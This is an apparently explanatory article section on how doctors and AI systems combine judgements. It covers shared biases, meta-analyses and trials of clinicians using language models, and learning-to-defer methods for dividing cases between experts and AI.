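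von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, looked for this combination in an online experiment. They told 46 lay people in Britain that colds are the most prevalent human disease, that influenza is common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. Participants then diagnosed 120 imaginary patients from lists of unspecific symptoms, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. For half of the cases, the suggestion came from an AI trained on equal numbers of the three diseases. For the other half, it came from an AI whose training cases were about 90% dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each AI was right exactly half of the time.

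Advice from the balanced AI lowered participants' odds of choosing dengue rather than a cold by about a fifth, and advice from the unbalanced AI raised them by more than half (0.79 × 2.00 = 1.58). As participants worked through the cases, they also chose dengue more often in their unaided answers if the AI was unbalanced, and less often if it was balanced.

This is weak evidence that the AI's bias compounded base-rate neglect. Participants showed little neglect for dengue at the start, since they chose it less often than a cold, so the AI had little to reinforce. Someone who sees an AI diagnose dengue in patient after patient might also reasonably conclude that dengue is common among these patients, and would then be using a false base rate rather than ignoring a true one.

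The sample is large enough to detect a strong effect when each participant sees both AIs, but too small to estimate the effect's size precisely, and it provides no evidence about doctors. The regression also has no term for differences between participants, so it treats 11,040 answers from 46 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Von Felten and colleagues label these tests exploratory because they changed the analysis after registering it.

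Their main registered result is more secure. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 55% of the time with the balanced AI and 12% with the unbalanced one. Unbalanced training can therefore pull some answers towards the overrepresented disease and make people ignore good advice.

### Classic errors in language models

Recent language models mostly avoid base-rate neglect when given the figures, even though they learn from text written by people, who are prone to the errors that Tversky and Kahneman described. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote new problems like the mammography one for models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their answers almost exactly matched Bayes' rule, even when the problems used percentages, a format in which most doctors get such problems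 wrong.

Models also do better than people at following the rule that two events cannot be more likely together than either is alone. Jhang cites *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, in which GPT-5 broke this rule in 18.8% of judgements and people in 58.5%. However, success on a famous version of a problem proves little, because the model may have been trained on it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev chose correctly in all 500 attempts at the classic problem but in none of 500 attempts at an adapted one, where its average confidence was about 95%. Across 30 such problems, it broke the rule in 54% of answers.

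Anchoring persists more widely, though its size varies. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a shoplifting case and the total of two dice. Raising the total from 3 to 9 lengthened Jev's sentence by 0.3 months, compared with 2.5 months for the German legal professionals. The effect was 0.05 months per point on the dice for Jev and 0.42 for the professionals (Kahneman gives 0.5, which comes from rounded sentence lengths). Jhang found that irrelevant numbers had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, nearly copied them.

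*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 30 management decisions that tested for six biases. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the models' bias. Anchoring was the only bias that appeared in the same direction as in people. On most of the other tests, such as those that described the same result as a gain or a loss, the models tended to shift the opposite way. They were still responding to something irrelevant, but their error would tend to offset an expert's.

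Models can err more easily on clinical cases because the misleading information looks relevant. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, anchoring rates ranged from 6.9% to 26.4% across models, with GPT-5.1 the highest. In one case, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 fixed on a patient's neurological symptoms and plausibly explained away the evidence against their diagnosis. A doctor could easily make the same mistake after reading the same notes. A language model is therefore better able to correct a doctor's arithmetic than an error caused by a misleading referral letter that both have read.

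### What a shared error costs

If an expert and an AI each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 cases. If they share a bias, most of their errors may fall on the same cases. The table is based on an assumed overlap of 16 cases.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert right** | 64 if errors are independent, 76 if shared | 16 if independent, 4 if shared |
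| **Expert wrong** | 16 if independent, 4 if shared | 4 if independent, 16 if shared |

With independent errors, the expert and the AI disagree on 32 cases, and each disagreement shows that one of them is wrong. An expert who resolves three-quarters of these disagreements correctly gets 64 + 24 = 88 cases right. With shared errors, they disagree on only 8 cases, and the same success rate gives 76 + 6 = 82. Even resolving every disagreement correctly would give only 84, compared with 96 if the errors were independent.

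Agreement between the expert and the AI is also less reliable when they share a bias. They are then right in 76 of the 92 cases on which they agree, or 83%, compared with 64 of 68, or 94%, when their errors are independent. An expert who counts the AI's correct evidence twice becomes too confident in an answer that is often right, whereas a shared bias makes her more confident in a wrong answer. A hospital that reviewed only the disagreements would miss 16 errors in every 100 cases if the bias were shared, compared with 4 if the errors were independent.

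## Team results compared with the expert alone and the AI alone

An expert who misuses an AI may still do better with it than without it. To find out whether the combination is worth having, researchers need results for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several versions of an AI or scored people in more than one way, so together they produced 370 comparisons.

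### Measuring the gap

Some experiments scored accuracy and others scored error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every comparison to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of how much participants vary:

g = correction × (team's average − baseline's average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical participant's score lies from the average. The correction is a number just below 1 that adjusts for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If assisted doctors get 76% of cases right, the AI alone gets 80%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, the team is 0.4 standard deviations behind the AI. With 20 people in each group, the correction is 0.98, and multiplying by it gives a g of −0.39. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

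On average, human-AI teams performed worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever had the better average in each experiment (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the standard deviation were 10 points, the team would score 2.3 points below its better member. The teams performed better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person would beat about 74% of people working unaided.

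Both figures may be slightly off. Small experiments with large gains over humans alone were overrepresented, which suggests that some disappointing results went unpublished and that 0.64 is too high. There was no such sign for the −0.23, but its baseline was the better of two measured averages, and the higher average is more likely to have been raised by chance. This makes the teams look a little worse than they were, mostly where the human and the AI were about equally good.

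### When teams gained and when they lost

| Experiments | Comparisons | Team against the better partner | Team against the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Decisions | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

Teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task than the human, but they beat both when the human was better. Experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong showed both results with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest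 that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves.

Teams did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at making decisions. The gain of 0.19 for creation could be due to chance, as its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in, whereas in most decision experiments both partners did the whole task and one answer had to be chosen.

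Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to the teams' results, and neither did the participants' expertise.

### What the average leaves out

The results varied widely, and 97.7% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat the better partner in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%). The average of −0.23 is therefore of little use to someone choosing a system for a particular clinic.

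The systems studied are also old, because the search ended seven months after ChatGPT appeared. In 65 of the 370 comparisons, the "AI" was a simulation set up by the experimenters. Results improved from a g of −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, although the later figure could be due to chance. The participants in 164 comparisons were online workers. The review required separate scores for the human and the AI, so it excluded tasks that only the two together can do.

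Vaccaro and colleagues add that average accuracy can be the wrong measure when rare errors do great harm. A hospital might reasonably keep a doctor working with an AI if the doctor slightly lowers average accuracy but catches the few mistakes that would kill someone.

### Doctors with language models

The best-known trial of doctors using a language model found almost no benefit. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to the model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with their usual resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with usual resources.

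A second trial by the group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 physicians on treatment decisions. Physicians with GPT-4 did better than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. This is human augmentation and not complementarity, because the team only about matched the AI, although Medical Economics' *AI chatbots enhance physician decision making but don't replace it* called the effect synergistic.

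Later trials have found larger gains from AI assistance, but the assisted doctors have still mostly done worse than the model alone. In Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, worked on difficult cases and could list three possible diagnoses for each. Those who saw GPT-5's suggestions included the right diagnosis 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those who did not and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial by Everett and colleagues, in which two ways of working with an AI both helped clinicians, but the clinicians still did worse than the AI alone.

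In the ALLIANCE trial, a language model saved physicians time without improving their accuracy. Johannes Knitza and colleagues gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three rheumatology cases, with or without Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), physicians with the software took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those without it. Physicians with the software put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for those without it.

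The software alone also scored 33.3%, so it could do little to improve the physicians' accuracy. The study used only three cases, all from published case reports, so one unusual case could have changed every figure substantially. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The physicians who used the software were 57% confident in their diagnoses on average, but only a third of those diagnoses were correct.

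| Trial | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without it |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2026 | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| ALLIANCE, 2026 | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The rows use different scores and cases, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

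Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed six clinical settings with 8,723 readings. In all six, clinicians with the AI did better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone.

Other trials show that doctors do better with an AI, but not whether they do better than the AI alone. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomised 84 Chinese physicians to use the internet alone or the internet plus a model trained on rare diseases. Among the 76 who finished, those with the internet alone were right in 28.0% of cases, and those who also had the model were right in 49.4%. But the physicians with the model were highly confident in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for the others. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*,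 the accuracy of 15 senior orthopaedic physicians rose from 58.7% to 83.3% after they saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They answered the same 40 cases twice, so part of that rise may come from a second look.

### Teams that beat both partners

Clear cases of complementarity with recent systems come from studies other than these trials of practising doctors. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) found that students with a language model outperformed both the students without it and the model alone. In the published version, the 68 students put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases with the model and 32.4% without it.

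Knitza worked on both this trial and ALLIANCE. Students with the model spent 505 seconds on a case, against 287 for students without it, while ALLIANCE's physicians more than halved their time. The students may have beaten their model because they used it to think for longer, but the two trials had different models, cases and participants, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this.

Khosravi and Huo also report on a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, on which the team solved 31.11% of tasks, humans alone 18.89% and the agent alone 0.67%. The agent alone was easy to beat because it solved almost no tasks, but the team also beat humans alone by 12.22 percentage points.

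*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of deciding how much stock to order, all starting from the recommendation of a standard mathematical method. Either a person adjusted the recommendation, a language model adjusted it, or the language model adjusted it and a person then made the final decision. The third arrangement scored 0.534 on average, about 10% above the better of the other two (0.484), and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Stock control may suit teams because a person can know things about future demand that past sales do not show.

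*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no clear difference between practising physicians assisted by AI and the AI alone. The assisted physicians' odds of a correct answer were 1.24 times those of the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so they could be usefully better or seriously worse than the AI.

### How much of the shortfall the biases explain

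A team beats the AI alone only if it corrects the AI's errors more often than it overrules the AI's right answers. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues kept their own wrong answer in 61 decisions where the AI was right, and switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 17. They made more than three times as many errors by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice.

Doctors in the kidney trial also made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, the doctor corrected it in 85 of 178 cases. When the first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, the doctor switched to a wrong answer in only 1 of 69 cases. The online workers in Kong and colleagues' study also did worse than GPT-4o mainly because they rejected good advice.

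Most of the gap between these teams and the AI alone therefore comes from giving the AI too little weight, and much less comes from double counting and automation bias. In the radiology experiment, however, the doctors' neglect of shared evidence cancelled the benefit of the AI's advice. ALLIANCE is another exception, with many cases of over-reliance and few of under-reliance, and its AI was no better than doctors using their ordinary resources.

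The same amount of neglect lowers a team's accuracy more when the AI is better. Suppose an expert is right on 70% of yes-or-no cases, her errors are independent of the AI's, and she keeps her own answer in a randomly chosen fifth of their disagreements. If the AI is right 72% of the time, the team scores 71.6%, which is 0.4 points below the AI alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the team scores 86%, which is 4 points below. The shortfall can therefore be large when the AI is strong, even if the expert behaves no worse. This probably accounts for part of the −0.54 in the meta-analysis.

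In clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that people intervened less to correct the AI when it had a large advantage, an effect they call the dominance trap. They also found that, despite automation bias, a team can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone if their errors differ enough.

According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 article in JAMA argued that once an AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, putting a physician back into the process tends to make results worse. The article cited the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of which were in medicine. The recent trials of doctors support the claim for written cases with a single known diagnosis.

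A written case, unlike a real patient, comes with the relevant facts already picked out, which removes much of the private information a doctor would contribute. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes a simulation in which experienced doctors still outperformed the AI, particularly at noticing critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations. An AI that beats doctors on written cases may therefore have a smaller lead in a clinic.

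### Interfaces and practice

A poor interface could also make experts ignore good advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, varied how 101 American radiologists saw GPT-4's diagnoses. A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working without AI. A bare diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

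Part of this came from differences in the accuracy of the advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65% of cases. In cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning gave no significant advantage. But the format did seem to affect how readily radiologists accepted errors. They followed wrong advice 63% to 80% of the time when it was the first item on a list, and at most 31% of the time in the other two formats.

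The interface cannot fully explain the difference, because the hotel-review and bird tasks had opposite results with the same interface. In the meta-analysis, adding explanations or confidence figures did not change the average result.

Lack of practice may explain why experts underuse AI advice in these trials, since most participants were using the system for the first time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Experts who underuse advice in a one-day trial may therefore use it more after months of working with the AI.

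Radiologists may have rejected the AI's findings less often because they had learned that it was usually right, or because they had stopped checking, so the falling rejection rate doesn't show that they were using it better. When they overrode the AI to diagnose a clot, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. Many of the overrides may have been mistakes, though treatment can also dissolve a clot in that time.

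General familiarity with language models seems to matter less than one might expect. In the kidney trial, 40% of the doctors in the AI group had never used one and 11% used one daily, but the benefit did not differ detectably between frequent and infrequent users. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Doctors also don't learn how often a chatbot is right about kidneys by using it for other purposes.

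## When handing over the decision improves results

Experts who see an AI's answer often reject it when it is right, and sometimes treat it as new evidence when it only reflects what they already know. An organisation can avoid both errors by having the expert decide some cases without seeing the AI's output and letting the AI decide the rest.

Each case should go to whichever of the two is likelier to be right on cases of that kind, after costs. The expert should decide a case with features x when

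P(expert right, given x) − c > P(AI right, given x)

Here c is the cost of the expert's time as a share of the cost of a wrong decision. If a reading costs $10 and a wrong decision costs $250, c is 0.04, and the expert's chance of being right has to exceed the AI's by more than 4 percentage points to justify the reading. When some errors do more harm than others, the rule is based on expected harm instead.

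The rule for handing over a decision doesn't depend on overall accuracy. An expert who is less accurate than the AI on average should still decide the cases where she is more accurate, if someone can identify them.

### Errors in recognisable cases

Suppose that 800 of a clinic's 1,000 patients look typical for their condition and 200 do not. The AI correctly diagnoses 88% of each group. A doctor who judges by resemblance correctly diagnoses 92% of the typical patients and 50% of the atypical ones.

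| Who decides | Typical cases right | Other cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 736 | 100 | 836 |
| AI | 704 | 176 | 880 |
| Doctor on typical cases, AI on the others | 736 | 176 | 912 |

A second doctor also gets 836 right, but her errors are spread evenly, so she is right on 83.6% of each kind of case. The AI is more accurate than she is on both kinds, so the clinic gains nothing by giving her any cases. The first doctor is useful because her errors fall in cases that the clinic can recognise beforehand. Dividing the cases adds 32 correct decisions to the AI's 880 and takes 800 readings, so at $10 a reading each extra correct decision costs $250.

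The benefit of dividing the cases depends on how accurately the clinic sorts them. Sending a typical case to the doctor adds 0.04 correct decisions on average, while sending her an unusual case by mistake loses 0.38, more than nine times as much. If the clinic missorts a tenth of each kind, the total number of correct decisions falls from 912 to 901. If it missorts three-tenths, dividing the cases works no better than using the AI alone.

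A computer can predict some biased judgements from data recorded before the decision. In the emergency department that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, doctors overestimated the risk of patients with textbook symptoms, and each patient's complaint was on record before anyone chose a test. A computer can't predict errors caused by a doctor's mood, because mood isn't recorded.

The AI's confidence can also help with the sorting, but calibration doesn't guarantee that it will. An AI that reports 88% for every case in the example is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence gives the clinic no way to sort them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on some datasets an AI's confidence was much the same whether its answer was right or wrong. Suppose instead that the AI is right on 99% of half of the typical cases and 77% of the other half, and that the clinic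 can tell the halves apart by the AI's confidence. The clinic can then leave the first half to the AI as well. The total rises to 396 + 368 + 176 = 940, and the doctor reads only 400 cases.

### How a system learns to defer

The two probabilities in the rule are unknown, so a system has to estimate them from past cases. An older method, rejection learning, hands a person any case where the model's confidence is too low. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) argues that this ignores how good that person is at the case. If a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment but the doctor is even worse, the model should decide even when its confidence is low. The paper shows that a fixed confidence cut-off is enough only if the person is equally good at every case.

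Learning to defer trains a model on the errors of the whole system, so a case the model passes to a person counts as an error if the person gets it wrong. In experiments, this method improved accuracy, fairness or both, even when the person was biased or inconsistent. But the people were simulated, so the results show that the method can work around a known kind of error, not that doctors make that kind of error.

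Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "ask the expert" as one more possible answer, so a system that chooses between two diagnoses has three outputs. Training rewards the system for putting weight on the correct diagnosis, and also for putting weight on "ask the expert" whenever the expert got that case right. Suppose the two diagnoses have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the expert is right on 70% of similar cases. Training brings the three outputs to the proportions 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, or 35%, 24% and 41% of the total. "Ask the expert" has the largest share, so the system passes the case to the expert, who is more likely to be right (70%) than the system's best diagnosis (60%).

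Mozannar and Sontag proved that this training leads to the best possible rule if the model can represent every possible rule. Real models can't, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the early methods can miss a perfect division of the cases even when the model can represent it.

Learning to defer also changes which cases the AI should be good at. In the clinic, raising the AI's accuracy on typical cases from 88% to 91% would add 24 correct decisions if it worked alone, but none if the doctor handled those cases. A three-point gain on unusual cases would add 6 whether the AI worked alone or with the doctor. A developer who tested the AI only on its own would therefore choose to improve it on typical cases, which wouldn't help the team.

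For each past case, the training data must include the information the AI can see, the correct answer and the expert's own answer. Hospitals rarely have all three. Once an AI is in use, the expert's recorded answer may already reflect its advice, and the correct answer is often missing for untested patients. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling many people's decisions, which should capture their shared biases but not individual doctors' habits.

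Standard methods for choosing among several experts need every expert's answer to every training case and assume that the same experts are always available. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for experts who work in shifts and whose accuracy changes over time, for instance when they are tired. It learns only from the results of the choices it makes, which is closer to what a hospital could record. Most deferral methods assume that the system doesn't affect the expert's accuracy, although experts may behave differently once a system chooses their cases.

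A biased expert may also be worth asking if someone corrects her answer afterwards. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows temperature changes well but always forecasts too high. The five doctors who overestimated a 20 mm lump by an average of 6 mm had an average squared error of 44. An AI with a squared error of 20 would never consult them if it had to use their answers unchanged. Subtracting 6 mm reduces their error to 8, which makes them worth consulting. On four sets of test data, a system that learned such corrections had a lower combined total of errors and fees than seven systems that used purchased answers unchanged. The method assumes that asking does not change the answer. That is true of a weather model, but a doctor who knew that a computer would subtract 6 mm might start adding 6 mm to her estimates.

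### Which X-rays should go to the radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues applied their sorting rule to the data from the chest X-ray experiment. For each level of the AI's prediction, the rule picks the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction, whichever has the lowest

m × expected error + cost of the radiologist's time

The researchers measured errors in missed diagnoses, counting a false alarm as half a miss. The dollar cost of one miss is m. A reading costs $10 with or without the AI's prediction, and the AI costs nothing.

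Nobody knows the right value of m, the cost of a miss, so the analysis covers a wide range. If a miss costs $100, $10 readings pay for themselves only if they prevent at least ten misses per 100 cases. Unassisted radiologists make errors equivalent to only about 12.4 misses per 100 cases, which leaves little room for such a gain. Below $100, the AI should therefore decide almost every case.

For airspace opacity, the best assignment of cases depends heavily on how well radiologists use the AI's prediction. If they combined it with their own reading by Bayes' rule, assisted radiologists would take most cases once misses were expensive. At $10,000 a miss, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because a Bayesian radiologist would agree with it on all of them. Given how radiologists actually behaved, the best assignment involves a human in at most 51% of cases, and in most of those the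 radiologist should not see the prediction.

An assisted radiologist is the best choice in few cases. When the AI's confident predictions helped radiologists, the AI alone did better still, and when its uncertain predictions harmed them, unassisted radiologists did better than the AI.

The researchers also plotted each assignment's average error against the radiologist time it uses. The best assignments form a frontier, which shows the lowest error attainable for each amount of time. At one end, the AI decides every case and uses no radiologist time. As m rises, the best assignment moves along the frontier, using more time and making fewer errors. Giving every case to an unassisted radiologist takes 2.8 minutes per patient and lies well off the frontier. The assignment with the fewest errors is more accurate than this and saves $4.90 of the $10 cost per patient, because the radiologist reads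 only about half of the X-rays.

This is a calculation from readings the radiologists had already made, and no radiologist has worked under the assignment. It also considers one finding at a time. If the AI rules out an opacity but a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for everything else, the clinic saves little. The AI's advantage also shrinks under some of the other accuracy standards Agarwal and colleagues tried, which would presumably shift more cases to radiologists.

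### A test on new cases

Two of the same economists tested this kind of assignment in a later experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people online to judge whether statements were true or false, showing them GPT-4o's probability that each was true. In the first round they measured V(x), the chance that a person who sees the AI's probability x gives the right answer. A calibrated AI acting alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If people who see "90%" are right 84% of the time, the AI should decide those statements, because it would be right 90% of the time, but if people who see "55%" are right 70% of the time, people should decide those.

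They call V a sufficient statistic because the system designer needs no other facts about people. Bias, effort and private information all affect V, but the designer doesn't need to separate their effects. In the radiology experiment, by contrast, the researchers had to observe all three arrangements directly.

V predicted that the best design would automate the statements on which the AI was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's probability for each. It predicted that hiding those probabilities would do almost as well. The plan for the second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants. The economists tested five designs in that round. Each design's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction, and the two leading designs were statistically indistinguishable. As in radiology, nearly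 all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, and very little came from helping people with the cases they kept.

The method can also estimate how a better AI would change the results, without a new experiment on people. When the economists replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best design gave people a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements. It was only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. That fits the model of Amin and colleagues, in which the AI alone eventually does best as it improves.

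The forecast depends on V staying the same regardless of which cases people receive and what the AI decides without them. That assumption held up well in a short experiment with lay participants, but the experiment is weaker evidence about a radiologist who works under the system for years.

### What a combination needs in order to beat both

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out when complementarity is impossible. They divide cases into kinds and assume that, within each kind, the team's error rate lies somewhere between the human's and the AI's. The weight on the human is 1 if the team does exactly as well as the human on that kind and 0 if it does exactly as well as the AI. Their condition for beating an AI that is better on average can be rearranged into

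average over cases of: weight on the human × (AI's error rate − human's error rate) > 0

In the clinic, a clean division means the doctor's judgement gets a weight of 1 in typical cases and 0 in the others. The gain is 0.8 × 1 × (0.12 − 0.08) = 0.032, or 32 extra correct decisions per 1,000.

If the weight is the same for every kind of case, the left-hand side is that weight times the difference between the two average error rates, which is negative when the AI is better on average. A doctor who always gives equal weight to their own judgement and the AI's therefore cannot beat an AI that is better on average. The condition also fails if the AI is at least as good as the doctor on every kind of case, as it was for the second doctor.

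The same formula applies to a doctor who sees the AI's answers. Suppose that the first doctor keeps to her own judgement with a weight of 0.9 on typical cases and 0.3 on unusual ones. The team's gain over the AI alone is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.006, or 6 cases per 1,000. If her weight on the unusual cases is 0.5, the team does worse than the AI by about 9 cases per 1,000. To improve on the AI, she has to rely mostly on its answers in the cases that fool her. A sorting rule does this for her by giving those cases to the AI.

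Donahue and colleagues also proved that a team that outperforms both the human and the AI cannot have a lower error rate than the human on every kind of case. If it did, the AI would have to be better than the human on every kind, and the team could not then outperform the AI. If each kind of case goes entirely to the human or the AI, typical patients are no worse off than before. If the team instead gives some weight to both, typical patients are slightly worse off, which matters if the kinds of case correspond to groups such as men and women.

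The assumption that the team never beats both the expert and the AI on a given kind of case is strict. If a doctor can tell for each patient whether the AI is wrong, the team might beat both. Campagner and colleagues analysed individual disagreements between the expert and the AI. If the team keeps every answer the two share, it beats both exactly when the expert is right in more than half of the disagreements where the team adopts her answer and the AI is right in more than half of those where the team adopts its answer. Their seven clinical datasets show how often experts were right when they overruled the AI.

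| Task | Experts alone | AI alone | Experts with the AI | Overrulings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, bowel video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation, capsule video | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

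The experts beat the AI only in the three studies where they were right more than half the time when they overruled it. In those studies they were also better than the AI to begin with. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, and the last two rows used real systems. The spinal study's nine-point gain is uncertain because the orthopaedists read only 12 images and sometimes changed an answer that they and the AI shared.

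### Why calibrated confidence isn't enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that giving each case to the more confident party can fail even when both parties are perfectly calibrated. Their theorem covers every fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a yes or no. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse than the less accurate party in some situations.

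For example, a doctor and an AI might each estimate the chance of illness in 100 patients. Both are calibrated: of the 50 patients each puts at 80%, 40 are ill, and of the 50 each puts at 40%, 20 are ill.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Actually ill | Doctor right | AI right | More confident party right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
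| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | | | 60 | 70 | 70 | 60 |

A party that estimates a 40% chance of disease would say "healthy" with 60% confidence, so a party that estimates 80% is more confident. In this clinic, the more confident party is wrong in every disagreement. Declaring all 20 of these patients healthy would bring the total number of correct diagnoses to 80, but finding this rule requires records of both judgements on the same patients. Even if a party's 80% estimates are calibrated overall, they may be right far less often when the other party says 40%.

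The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that following the more confident party usually fails. But it explains why learning to defer needs the expert's past answers as well as the AI's. Peng and colleagues note that combining judgements is safe if we know either that the parties' errors are independent or how their judgements are related. Independence is hard to assume when an expert and an AI look at the same scan.

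The theorem's one exception is that following a calibrated party cannot do harm when that party is completely certain; 95% certainty is not enough. One party could therefore decide by default while the other overrules only obvious mistakes. Meehl thought clinicians should treat a formula this way, for example by overruling its prediction about a professor when they know he has broken his leg.

### Merging the two judgements

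Steyvers and colleagues tested their formula for merging human and machine answers on distorted pictures of animals and everyday objects. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and image classifiers gave a continuous score. According to OpenGov Asia, the merged answers were more accurate than those of people or machines alone, and more accurate than merged answers from two people or two algorithms.

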